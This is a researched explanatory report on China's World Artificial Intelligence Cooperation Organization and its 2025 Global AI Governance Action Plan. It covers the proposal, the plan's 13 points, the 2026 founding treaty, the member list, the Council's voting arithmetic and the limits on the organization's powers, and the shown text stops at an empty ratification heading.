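# China's World AI Cooperation Organization and Global AI Governance Action Plan

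## What did China propose in 2025, and why then?

In July 2025, the Chinese government proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international organization of states. Its stated aims are to help countries develop and use artificial intelligence (AI), especially in the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), and to bring national AI rules and technical standards closer together. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). A companion document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan), came out on the same day as the proposal and sets out recommendations in 13 points.

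### Li Qiang's speech

Li Qiang, China's premier and its second-ranking official, made the proposal on 26 July 2025 at the opening of the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts every July. The government issued a summary of the speech, which the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) translated, but not the full text. Li warned that AI risked becoming the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, according to Goh's Reuters report, *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*. That was the most widely quoted line of the speech, but it does not appear in the government's summary.

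Li listed a short supply of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent among the bottlenecks. He named no country, but he was fairly obviously referring to the United States, which restricts exports to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them on the ground that they could strengthen China's military. He also called global AI governance "still fragmented", said countries differ greatly in their regulatory concepts and institutions, and asked for a framework with broad consensus as soon as possible.

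Li spoke only briefly about risk. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), he mentioned hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and AI proliferation, and said that society urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security. Some English versions use "safety" instead of "security" because the Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both. He added that AI must remain a tool that humans control, as CGTN reported in *Premier Li Qiang* (2025). In the published accounts of his speech, this is the closest he came to mentioning loss of control, the risk that an advanced AI system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop.

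The proposal takes up one sentence of the official summary. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, gave more detail that afternoon at a meeting with representatives of over 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany. According to *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), WAICO would promote cooperation on innovation by matching supply with demand and removing barriers to the movement of "production factors" across borders. It would narrow the gap between rich and poor countries through capacity building, meaning the training, equipment, technology and advice that help a country develop and use AI. It would also align national strategies, rules and technical standards so that a common framework could form gradually.

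Two of Ma's three goals concern economic development. The third concerns governance, and he made it conditional on full respect for countries' differing policies and practices. He did not propose in his remarks that WAICO have the power to inspect laboratories, license models or penalise members.

Almost all other details were undecided. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) reported that the government was "tentatively considering" Shanghai for the headquarters and would discuss the arrangements with countries willing to join. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety and whose staff attended the opening, reported in its *Special Edition* on the conference that it had found no timeline. Some reports overstated how far the plan had progressed. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*,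 wrote for the German broadcaster DW that Li had announced the "creation" of a Chinese-led body, but Li had only announced a proposal to create one.

The Action Plan is separate from WAICO. The conference published the finished text on the same day, and no country had to negotiate or sign it. The English version posted by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), does not mention WAICO, and Concordia AI pointed out that the document carries the conference's name, not the central government's. A government could therefore welcome the plan without joining the organization, or join without taking a position on the plan.

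### The Chinese initiatives of 2023 and 2024

Concordia AI judged Li's main messages on capacity building, safety and cooperation to be very similar to those of his speech at the same conference a year earlier. But the proposed institution was new in 2025, and it came after nearly two years of diplomatic groundwork.

Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, in October 2023. The Chinese text, in the Shanghai Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), gives equal weight to development and security and already calls for a governance framework with broad consensus. It also states that anyone supplying AI products or services to another country should respect that country's sovereignty, obey its laws and accept its jurisdiction. It opposes using a technological lead in AI to manipulate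 public opinion abroad or interfere in another country's politics.

In 2024 Chinese diplomats took the development half of this programme to the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building. China also co-chairs, with Zambia, a "group of friends" on the subject. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, puts its membership at eighty countries and UN entities. Also in 2024, China issued a practical plan, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. In July 2025 Ma cited both that plan and the UN resolution as work that WAICO would carry forward.

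None of these steps created a standing body. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation, and a group of friends is an informal caucus of diplomats. A treaty organization, by contrast, usually has a staff, a budget, a permanent headquarters in a host country, and members with defined rights.

### What else existed

When Li spoke in July 2025, UN member states had already agreed to create two mechanisms on AI, but neither was running yet. The Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, provided for both. An Independent International Scientific Panel would assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance would bring governments and others together for talks. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 and scheduled the Dialogue's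 first session for Geneva in July 2026, the month in which the 29 countries signed WAICO's treaty.

Western governments had led work on AI governance elsewhere. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted non-binding principles on AI in 2019. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 European states, opened for signature a legally binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty. China and most countries of the Global South belong to neither organization.

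"Fragmented" was a fair description of these efforts, and it also shows where China saw an opportunity. Developing countries had seats at the UN, but its scientific panel and dialogue do not train engineers or build data centres. The OECD and Council of Europe texts offered these countries principles and legal duties that other governments had largely drafted.

Chinese officials call the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, yet China proposed a separate organization. Ma said WAICO would complement the UN and its agencies, and the Action Plan likewise supports the early launch of both the panel and the Dialogue. This explanation fits WAICO's first two goals, which involve projects that the panel and the Dialogue were never meant to run. The third goal, coordinating governance rules, overlaps much more with the UN's work because it is close to the Dialogue's purpose. China would also have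 far more say over the agenda in an organization of its own design, based in Shanghai, than it has in the General Assembly.

### The American plan, three days earlier

The White House had published a very different document, America's AI Action Plan, on 23 July, three days before Li's speech. *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a White House press release of 24 July, says the plan was unveiled "yesterday", and Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, also gives a three-day gap. Geopolitechs dated the plan to 24 July, two days before the speech, while Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) gives the gap as "just days".

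The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. One of its three parts, on diplomacy and security, has a section titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The full text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecoms standards) among the bodies that have proposed AI frameworks or strategies. It says that too many of these efforts have favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan calls for the United States to use its position in these bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation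 and "counter authoritarian influence".

Under other sections of the US plan, the government would export complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". It would also enforce chip export controls more strictly and press allies to adopt matching controls. The Chinese plan, by contrast, names no other country, as Just Security observed.

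The American and Chinese approaches overlapped in some ways. The American plan also addresses safety, proposing research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks. Both governments were also offering their own technology to foreigners. Li told his audience that China would share its "technological products" with other countries. This offer differed from the American export programme in tone and conditions, but less in the technology that recipients would install.

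WAICO was probably not a direct reply to the American plan. The conference takes place every July, and the three days between the two announcements left very little time to devise an international organization, give it three goals and pick a likely city. Mok allows that the timing may be coincidence. Chinese officials could expect the American plan, since Trump had ordered it early in his second term, and they may have sharpened the wording of the speech accordingly. But the wider American turn away from international rule-making better explains the timing. Basu points to the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance made winning the AI race the priority and treated safety concerns as a hindrance. This turn explains China's opportunity better than its ambition, because Xi's 2023 initiative and the 2024 UN resolution both came before Trump returned to office.

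### Xi's remarks at APEC

Xi presented the proposal to other heads of government on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. APEC is a forum of 21 economies that includes China and the United States. Trump had met Xi in Busan two days earlier and left South Korea before the leaders' meeting began.

The official English text of Xi's *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (2025) has one sentence on WAICO. In it, Xi said that China "has proposed" the organization and hopes it will give other countries "public goods on AI" as members work together on their development plans, rules and technical standards. He also said that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair", but named no specific danger or safety measure. He offered to work with APEC members on AI literacy and on narrowing the digital divide.

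Li proposed the organization in July on behalf of the Chinese government, and Xi endorsed it three months later at APEC, the first time he had done so at a summit of leaders. Several outlets nevertheless credit Xi with the idea. DW reported that he "proposed" a global organization at the summit, as did TechInformed, working from Xinhua's account. A Xinhua report that Fudan University republished as *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) shows how the confusion arises. It says that Xi proposed WAICO at APEC and, a paragraph later, that Li had formally announced the proposal "earlier", in July.

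### Public goods, sovereignty and who takes part

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from it, as with street lighting. Chinese officials use the phrase more loosely. Li said AI itself should become an international public good, Ma called WAICO one, and Xi spoke of public goods that WAICO would provide. Some of what is on offer fits the economists' definition, such as a shared technical standard, a published safety finding or a model that anyone may download. Chips and computing time do not fit it, because they are scarce and suppliers can withhold them. When officials call AI as a whole a public good, they are making a claim about how countries ought to share it and implicitly criticizing export controls.

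Sovereignty is a state's right to run its own affairs without outside interference. In the Chinese texts, it means that foreign AI companies must obey local law, a protection with clear appeal for governments that depend on imported technology. It also limits what any common framework can require, because each country keeps its own policies on matters such as censorship, surveillance and privacy. By contrast, states that join the Council of Europe's treaty accept duties about how AI may affect the rights of people under their own jurisdiction. Sovereignty could also conflict with safety rules if those rules required outsiders to inspect a country's laboratories.

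The last distinction is between multilateral governance, in which member states negotiate and vote, and multi-stakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups share in the decisions. The internet is the standard example of multi-stakeholder governance. ICANN, a non-profit, coordinates its domain names, and governments there mostly advise. Chinese officials have objected to that arrangement for decades, and Mok expects them to seek a state-led system for AI, with little or no say for the private sector and civil society.

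The Chinese documents are more accommodating on paper. The 2023 initiative welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organizations and individual citizens, and the last point of the Action Plan has "multi-stakeholder" in its title. But these passages offer only the right to take part in discussions, not to vote. When Ma invited others to help prepare WAICO, he addressed the invitation to countries.

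## What does the Action Plan ask countries to do?

The Action Plan runs to about 1,500 words in English. No government signed it, so it isn't binding under international law on any country, including China. In the version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sentences open with "we call for", "we encourage", "we support" and, most often, "we need to", but the text doesn't define who "we" are. The plan creates no regulator, sets no deadlines and commits no money.

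Some early coverage was unclear about what the Action Plan commits governments to. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) credits the announcement to China and to Li. This reasonably describes whose policy it is, but it can suggest a government commitment. China Innovation Watch's *China rallies world for AI rules* (2025) mentions UN-aligned safety standards within 12 months, a target that does not appear in the official text.

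The plan lists six principles before its 13 points. Under these principles, AI should serve humanity, respect national sovereignty, align with development goals, be safe and controllable, be fair and inclusive, and rest on open cooperation. The plan does not rank them, although they can conflict. For example, open cooperation can make AI harder to control, because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it.

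### The 13 points

The first three points concern innovation and industrial use. In point 1, the Action Plan urges everyone, from governments and companies to individual citizens, to build digital infrastructure and spread AI. Under point 2, countries would set up platforms for scientific cooperation, coordinate their regulation and remove "technology barriers", a phrase broad enough to include export controls. Point 3 lists places to use AI, including factories, hospitals, schools, farms and self-driving cars.

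Points 4, 6 and 7 cover the infrastructure, data and energy that AI systems need. Point 4 calls for clean power, networks, data centres and common standards for computing power, with support for the Global South, but does not specify who would pay. Point 6 supports a "lawful, orderly and free flow of data" across borders and perhaps a global mechanism for sharing it. The words "lawful" and "orderly" leave room for governments to keep their own restrictions. Point 6 also covers privacy and bias. Point 7 proposes joint standards for AI's energy and water use, along with work on low-power chips.

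Point 5 covers open source, meaning software and models that anyone may download, use and modify. Companies and developers would carry out most of this point by building cross-border communities and sharing technical documentation. The plan limits sharing to "non-sensitive" technology but does not define the term, so each country can decide what to withhold. It also calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities.

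Point 8, on standards, relies on existing organizations: the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. National standards bodies would talk to each other more, and industry would help speed up the writing of standards on security, industrial use and ethics. ANSI also counts the computing-power standards in point 4 and the efficiency standards in point 7 among the plan's main proposals on standards.

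Point 9 deals most directly with governments as users of AI. Under it, they should become "leaders and pacesetters" by using reliable systems in health care, education and transport. They should also regularly assess the safety of those systems, protect personal data, and respect patents and software copyrights.

Point 11 asks governments to carry out their commitments in the Global Digital Compact and to treat the UN as the main channel. Point 12, on capacity building, is the only one addressed to "leading countries in AI". It encourages them to help developing countries through joint laboratories, training, shared datasets and infrastructure, but gives no amounts. Point 13 invites companies to compare experience. It also invites think tanks and international forums to set up ongoing discussions among researchers, developers and officials.

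Judging by the purpose stated in each heading, eight of the plan's 13 points are about building AI or spreading its use (points 1 to 6, 9 and 12). Two are about preventing harm (point 7 on energy and the environment, and point 10 on safety), and three are about how countries and organizations should cooperate (points 8, 11 and 13). Safety is the main subject of only point 10, but all nine points from the fifth onwards mention safety, security, privacy, bias or environmental problems. *From innovation to deployment* (Wu, 2025), written at Fudan University in Shanghai, similarly concludes that the plan treats AI less as a laboratory innovation than as infrastructure to put to use around the world.

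### The safety point

Point 10 begins by asking countries to assess AI risks in good time, propose measures against them and work towards a "widely recognized safety governance framework". It does not list the risks, and the only dangers it mentions are misuse and threats to data. The plan refers to loss of control only indirectly, through the word "controllability" in the introduction and the principles.

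The next request is to "explore categorized and tiered management approaches", in which regulators sort AI systems by type and level of risk and apply stricter rules to the riskier ones. The plan also asks countries to build a system for testing and evaluating risks.

The ministry's English is hard to follow on sharing information and responding to emergencies. Xinhua's translation, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers more clearly to "the sharing of threat information" and to emergency response mechanisms. For instance, a laboratory that discovered a way to remove a model's safeguards might warn other laboratories whose models had the same weakness. An emergency mechanism would set out in advance who contacts whom after a serious incident.

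The rest of the point calls for more spending on research and for data security, including in the handling of training data. It asks developers to follow secure development standards and make their systems more transparent and interpretable. It also asks countries to "explore" traceability for AI services to prevent misuse. The plan does not explain traceability, but the term usually refers to records that let an investigator trace an output back to the service that produced it. Finally, the plan asks for open platforms where countries can share good practice.

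Point 12 proposes platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, one of the plan's more practical safety ideas. A small state that accepted another country's test results would not need its own testing laboratory, though it would have to trust the tests. Concordia AI read the plan as strong support for international measures "such as joint testing and emergency protocols". This reading is a little generous, because accepting someone else's results is not the same as testing together. Concordia AI also noted that no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying out the plan.

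The plan's omissions matter most for the most advanced models. It sets no capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. It also sets no limits on training, provides no means of verification, and names no organization to run evaluations.

The Action Plan sets no warning lines, red lines or risk thresholds for AI, although all three had been proposed in China by the time of the 2025 conference or during it. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed warning lines and red lines at the 2024 conference, according to Concordia AI. During the 2025 conference, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and AI research that runs without human control.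 A companion report tested 18 leading models against these thresholds. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called this a significant step but said Chinese work on evaluating risks was far less mature than American and British work. In the same week, a group of Chinese and foreign scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, issued the "Shanghai Consensus", which called for global red lines that outsiders could verify.

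### What accepting the safety point would involve

A middle-income country might have no company building frontier models, but have a health ministry that runs a chatbot to advise patients, based on a model downloaded from a Chinese developer. If that country accepted point 10, it would probably do so in a public statement, because there is nothing to sign.

The government would then have to assess the chatbot's risks, but it could choose who did this, how often, and what result would be bad enough to take the chatbot offline. The plan asks countries only to "explore" tiered management, so a single committee meeting on the subject would be enough. For testing, the ministry could hire a laboratory to put several hundred medical questions to the chatbot in local languages, or it could accept the developer's own results. If the chatbot began to recommend dangerous doses of a drug, the government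 should share that information, but the plan does not say with whom, or how serious an incident has to be before it is shared. Any increase in spending on safety research would meet the plan's request for more.

To check whether the government had done what it promised, an outsider could look for a published list of risk tiers, test reports, a contact point for incidents and a line in the budget. These would be decent evidence of effort, but the plan requires none of them, so a government without any would not be in breach, and no one has the job of checking. A country with a frontier developer would be in much the same position, since nothing in point 10 would stop a company from training or releasing any model it liked.

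When the plan came out, China could already have claimed to be doing much of what it asks. ANSI lists Chinese laws and regulations since 2017 on data security, personal information, algorithms and generative AI. China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of guidelines aimed mainly at companies, dates from September 2024, according to AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*.

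### The plans of July 2026

A year later, on 17 July 2026, Chinese ministries released a successor of sorts, the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, at the same conference. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, issued it jointly with other departments, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). Unlike the earlier plan, it carries the government's own name. It covers eight areas: data, computing power, open source, industrial use, talent, rules and standards, safety, and ethics.

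The Chinese text, printed in the Beijing News's *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》公布* (2026), is more specific than the 2025 plan in places. It proposes "trusted data spaces" for moving data across borders in certain fields, affordable computing services for developing countries, and shared systems for certifying skills. It also covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the effect of AI on jobs, neither of which the 2025 plan mentions. Like that plan, it has no deadline or budget and does not specify who will carry out each part.

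Its section on safety is weaker. The ministries kept emergency response, interpretability, the prevention of misuse and a platform for good practice. They left out risk assessment, tiered management, the testing system and traceability, and limited the sharing of threat information to cybersecurity threats. Tiered management appears instead in a separate plan on AI ethics that came out the same day under the guidance of the industry ministry. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), that ministry will work with international organizations to put the ethics plan into practice, so it is at least clear who is responsible.

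It is unclear how far the eight-area plan grew out of the 2025 one. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) links it to Xi's idea of AI as an international public good and to UN calls for cooperation, and does not mention the 2025 plan. Still, the two plans share some distinctive wording, such as an "open-source compliance system". *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, notes that the new plan does not name WAICO, but calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". The plan's section on rules gives that reading some support, because it repeats almost exactly the third goal that Ma set out for WAICO in 2025.

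### What the plan changed in its first year

*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a review from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, is the fullest account of the first year. It concludes that global governance has moved from principles towards working mechanisms and projects. The centre is not neutral, because it was one of the initiatives launched at the conference's opening ceremony on 26 July 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). Even so, the review acknowledges that some platforms and projects have not yet been shown to work in practice.

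Much of what it lists began before the plan. Its section on progress since July 2025 opens with the General Assembly resolution on capacity building, which dates from 2024. It also includes the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue, which governments had agreed on before the plan was released. The October 2025 training workshop in Shanghai, for 38 people from 21 countries, was the third in a series, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* had described such workshops as part of China's capacity-building diplomacy before the plan was released. Basu dates the China-BRICS AI centre to January 2025. The NDRC's annual collection of cooperation stories reached its third edition in 2026, so it also began before the plan.

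Yao also includes ordinary business, such as Tencent's investment of more than $150 million in cloud services in Saudi Arabia and self-driving trucks from the Chinese company Westwell at the port of Felixstowe in England. These companies had commercial reasons to expand abroad even without a plan.

The public projects are better candidates. According to Yao, Mazu, the China Meteorological Administration's AI-based warning system for extreme weather, was running in seven countries by April 2026, and more than 40 countries used cloud versions. In July 2026 Xi promised to enable 30 countries to use it, according to *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance* in the Daily News, a Botswanan newspaper. It is unclear how many of the 30 would be new users. Xi also promised AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League. These projects closely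 match what point 12 encourages leading countries to do, but they also match the capacity-building plan China issued in 2024.

There is less evidence on safety. Ministers from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed to promote the launch of an AI Safety Network covering safety assessment, early warning, deepfake detection and emergency response. Of everything Yao describes, this is the closest to point 10, but an agreement to promote a launch does not show that the network is operating. Within China, officials continued to revise the 2024 Safety Governance Framework, which had reached version 3.0 by September 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. This work also began before the Action Plan. Frontier models were also being tested regularly against thresholds by then, but the platform Concordia AI describes is its own, not a government's.

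## What has the organization become?

By November 2026, WAICO had a signed treaty and 38 founding members, but China was still setting up the organization. The treaty is the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (the Agreement). It turns the goals Ma described in 2025 into legal functions, but gives the organization very little power over its members.

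### From proposal to treaty

The first governments signed the Agreement ten days short of a year after Li's speech. On 17 June 2026, when Chinese officials presented a white paper on global governance in Beijing, China was still "stepping up preparations" and inviting all parties to join, according to a Xinhua report that Fudan University republished. By comparison, Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) notes that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, took many years to conclude. WAICO probably moved faster because its treaty asks little of members, and governments have much less to argue over when they won't be inspected.

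Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a senior official in Vladimir Putin's office. BRICS Africa Channel reported that Science Minister Blade Nzimande represented South Africa.

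Xi announced the new organization the next day at the opening of WAIC. He called it a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the same month he made the promises about weather warnings and regional AI cooperation centres. Those were commitments by China, since WAICO could not have made them while its treaty was a day old and not yet in force.

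The claim in Xinhua's headline needs a qualification. Governments had already worked together on AI in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, but no treaty created that partnership, so WAICO does seem to be the first treaty organization devoted to AI. The partnership has links to the OECD. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China, treats it as WAICO's counterpart.

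António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and spoke at the conference. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", which is close to Li's complaint a year earlier. WAICO is not a UN body, though his presence could suggest otherwise. The ministry describes it as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which any organization can do without belonging to the UN.

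Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers to sign, and the other six signed through their embassies in Beijing.

### Who joined and who did not

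SESEC's list of the first 37 members puts Russia under Asia and Georgia under Europe:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
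| Caribbean and Latin America (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not name the new member.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is actually about two-fifths, or roughly 3.3 billion people, and China alone accounts for more than 40 per cent of those people.

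None of the 37 countries belongs to the OECD. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and every member of the European Union are missing, so apart from China the list includes hardly any country with a company near the frontier of AI. Germany and South Korea heard the proposal at Ma's meeting in July 2025, but neither is on the list. Georgia is on the list and also signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024, so at least one government evidently considers the two compatible.

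The absence of Global South countries matters more because the organization says it answers the Global South's call. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list. Ludovika, the website of a Hungarian university of public service, calls India's absence the notable one because Brazil, Russia and South Africa, its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies, all signed. It cites Pakistan as one of two reasons for India's absence. Seven of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations are on the list, but Singapore, the region's most advanced AI economy, is not.

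The UN group of friends on AI capacity building has about twice as many participants as WAICO has founding members. This is unsurprising, because joining the group requires no dues or parliamentary vote.

### What the Agreement contains

The text is public, and Digital Watch, a digital policy website, hosts a copy. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has written the fullest legal analysis so far, which goes through the text's main articles.

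Under Article 2, WAICO's four purposes are to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to expand international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the AI divide between countries, and to address AI's risks collectively while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI".

Article 3 lists what the organization will do. It will run a platform that matches supply with demand among members, which could, for example, connect a health ministry that needs a diagnostic system with a company that sells one. It will support capacity building, scientific cooperation and open-source development. It will also "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, promote global governance that converges with the UN process, and cooperate with other international organizations.

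The list includes no separate function for the fourth purpose, on risk. Article 3, as Magliveras sets it out, does not mention testing models, reporting incidents or responding to emergencies, all of which appear in some form in the Action Plan's safety point. WAICO could still do this work under its functions on governance rules and sharing best practice, but members would have to agree to start it. Ludovika observes that none of the statements on WAICO discussed human rights, unless references to safe use are read generously.

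Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI. Indonesia's government described the organization the same way when it joined, according to MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026). Autonomous weapons are therefore outside its remit. The line is less clear for general-purpose models, because an army and a hospital can run the same one. Stopping such a model from helping with cyberattacks could count as a civilian or a military subject, so a member that disliked the subject could object that it was military.

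WAICO has two organs: a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects its chairperson at its annual plenary session, taking fair geographical spread into account, and can set up subsidiary bodies. According to SESEC, it can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. SESEC's summary doesn't mention observer status for companies or civil society groups.

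Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions on a scale based on their class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. That system has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries, so Lesotho would pay far less than China. Magliveras finds the choice of model puzzling. The article also lets WAICO earn revenue from its projects and accept contributions from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these outside contributions, and they must not distort the organization's purposes. Magliveras mentions no cap on them, so the protection depends on how strictly the Council applies the second condition.

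Membership is open to all states under Article 10, with no criteria, although the Council must approve each application. A member can leave under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still owes whatever it had been due to pay.

### How the voting works

The Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of all members are present. It first seeks consensus. If it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a decision passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. Magliveras describes no veto and no extra voting weight for large countries or large contributors.

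He calculates that with 29 members, 13 votes could carry a decision, but it would take 14 if everyone present votes. The quorum is two-thirds of the members, which rounds up to 20, and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14. He also warns that with three members a single vote could be enough, but the quorum would then be two, and both members would have to agree to reach two-thirds.

His figures become correct once somebody abstains, provided that abstainers do not count as "voting". The UN General Assembly follows that convention, and WAICO's Council may well do so too. If one of the 20 members present abstains, 19 are voting, two-thirds of 19 is 12.7, and 13 votes are enough. If one of two members present abstains, the other decides alone. More abstentions lower the bar further:

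| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if all members attend and vote | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and half abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 29 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| 38 | 26 | 26 | 18 | 9 |

So nine countries out of 38 could in theory make a decision for the whole organization. This is an extreme case, because it requires 12 members to be absent and 13 more to abstain. If the Council instead counted abstainers as voting, an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against, and 18 would remain the minimum.

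Under the same rule, 13 votes against are enough to block a decision when all 38 members vote, because the other 25 fall one short of the required 26. The 13 African members on SESEC's list could therefore block any decision by voting together, or by all staying away, since the remaining 25 members would not make a quorum. China, with one vote, would need 12 allies to block a proposal and 25 to pass one. Its influence will have to come from other sources, such as its technology, its money and its position as host, and from the search for consensus that comes before any vote.

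The voting and funding rules are public, in Articles 7 and 9, though some accounts have described them as secret. The Council has yet to set other terms, including its rules of procedure, the chairperson's powers, the financial regulations and the actual scale of contributions.

### Can it bind, inspect or punish its members?

WAICO can require its members to pay their contributions. None of the articles Magliveras analyses gives it the power to inspect a laboratory, demand information about a model, license a developer, or fine or suspend a state. It is therefore not a global AI regulator.

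Whether WAICO could make binding rules on AI is a slightly more open question. Magliveras suggests that it might one day produce "hard law", meaning legally binding principles and guidelines, without a new treaty. This seems doubtful, because international organizations generally have only the powers their members give them, and the verbs in Article 3 are "align", "coordinate", "promote" and "share". The Council could set a common technical standard under that article, but a member that ignored it would probably not breach any obligation unless it had separately agreed to be bound.

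Suppose a company in a member state released an open model that hackers used to break into hospital networks abroad. The Council could set up a working group, recommend safeguards or draft a shared standard for open releases. It could not order the company to stop distributing the model or send experts to examine how the company had trained it. If the company's own government did nothing, the other members could respond only through diplomacy.

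Some of the confusion may come from readers mistaking a proposal for a description of the real organization. A Völkerrechtsblog piece published eight days after the signing uses the name WAICO for the much stronger organization it proposes. That organization would monitor compliance and make binding decisions on high-risk AI. It would also have a technology transfer fund, a shared pool of computing power, and an advisory council in which developers, affected communities and governments have an equal voice.

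Two other claims, that companies would have votes in WAICO and that it would run a compensation fund, date from November 2025, eight months before there was a treaty. In the Agreement as Magliveras describes it, only states can be members and only members can vote. Companies may give money if the Council approves, but this doesn't give them a seat. By his account, the funding article covers how WAICO raises its budget and contains no scheme for paying victims of AI.

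### Ratification

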